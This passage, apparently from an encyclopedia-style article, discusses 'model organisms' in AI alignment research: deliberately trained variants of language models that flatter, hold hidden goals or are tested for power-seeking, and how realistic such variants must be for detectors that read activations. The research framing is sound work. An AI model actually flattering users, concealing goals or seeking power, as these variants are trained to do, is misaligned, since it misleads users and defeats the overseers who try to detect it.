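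The encyclopedia gives two reasons to doubt the use of artificial neural networks as model organisms for humans and animals: the networks share no evolutionary history with them, and researchers only partly understand how the networks work. The first objection is much weaker when the target is another language model. The second still applies, because researchers can't confirm that two mechanisms match if they understand neither.

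### How natural does a variant need to be?

Arcadia Alignment argues that researchers should build more natural model organisms. Its own tests somewhat support this, because a model that brings up its training documents in unrelated conversations is a poor stand-in for any model a developer would release.

Others think the need for realism depends on what a variant is for. Francis Rhys Ward's taxonomy, *Three types of model organism*, includes worst-case and constructed organisms. A comment in the discussion explains the difference. A worst-case organism should set an upper limit on how difficult a problem is, such as finding a hidden goal, so it does not have to behave or work internally like a realistic model. A constructed organism doesn't have to be difficult, but it should behave like the real case so that researchers can learn about that case. Other comments propose adding models trained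 to test whether a dangerous capability is possible, and models that lack part of the usual post-training.

*On model organisms*, a personal view by a member of Arcadia's team, raises a similar question about what a researcher is studying. The subject could be a production model used to learn about language models in general, the effects of a particular intervention, or a model with a particular property. The same flattering variant might serve more than one of these purposes. It provides direct evidence of what its own training does, but only indirect evidence about other flattering models.

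A comment under *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argues that a proposed experiment on whether GPT-4 might be inclined to seek power would reveal little about what the model "wants". It would mostly show what the model can do and which behaviours its fine-tuning data allow. The same objection applies to sycophancy. If researchers train a model to flatter and it does, this shows that it can learn to flatter, but not that ordinary training would have made it do so.

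These positions conflict less than they seem to. An unrealistic variant is useful as a worst case only if it is harder than natural cases, and the results of Szablewski and colleagues suggest that many variants are easier, at least for tools that read activations. A detector that succeeds on an easy variant may still fail on an ordinary model. Researchers who claim to have tested the worst case don't need their variant to look natural, but they do need some evidence of how its difficulty compares with that of natural cases.

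Making variants more natural still requires researchers to make choices. Biologists have re-exposed laboratory mice to microbes to make their immune systems more realistic, but Nemati argues that in studies of behaviour, richer laboratory environments also determine which behaviours an animal can show. Integrated DPO similarly requires someone to decide what the original training data would have looked like if they had contained the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues taught OLMo to mention submarines, using either generated data or data adapted from an existing source. With generated data, the behaviour was about as frequent but generally harder to read in the activations. Nobody knows which kind of data produces a habit closer to one that would arise by itself.
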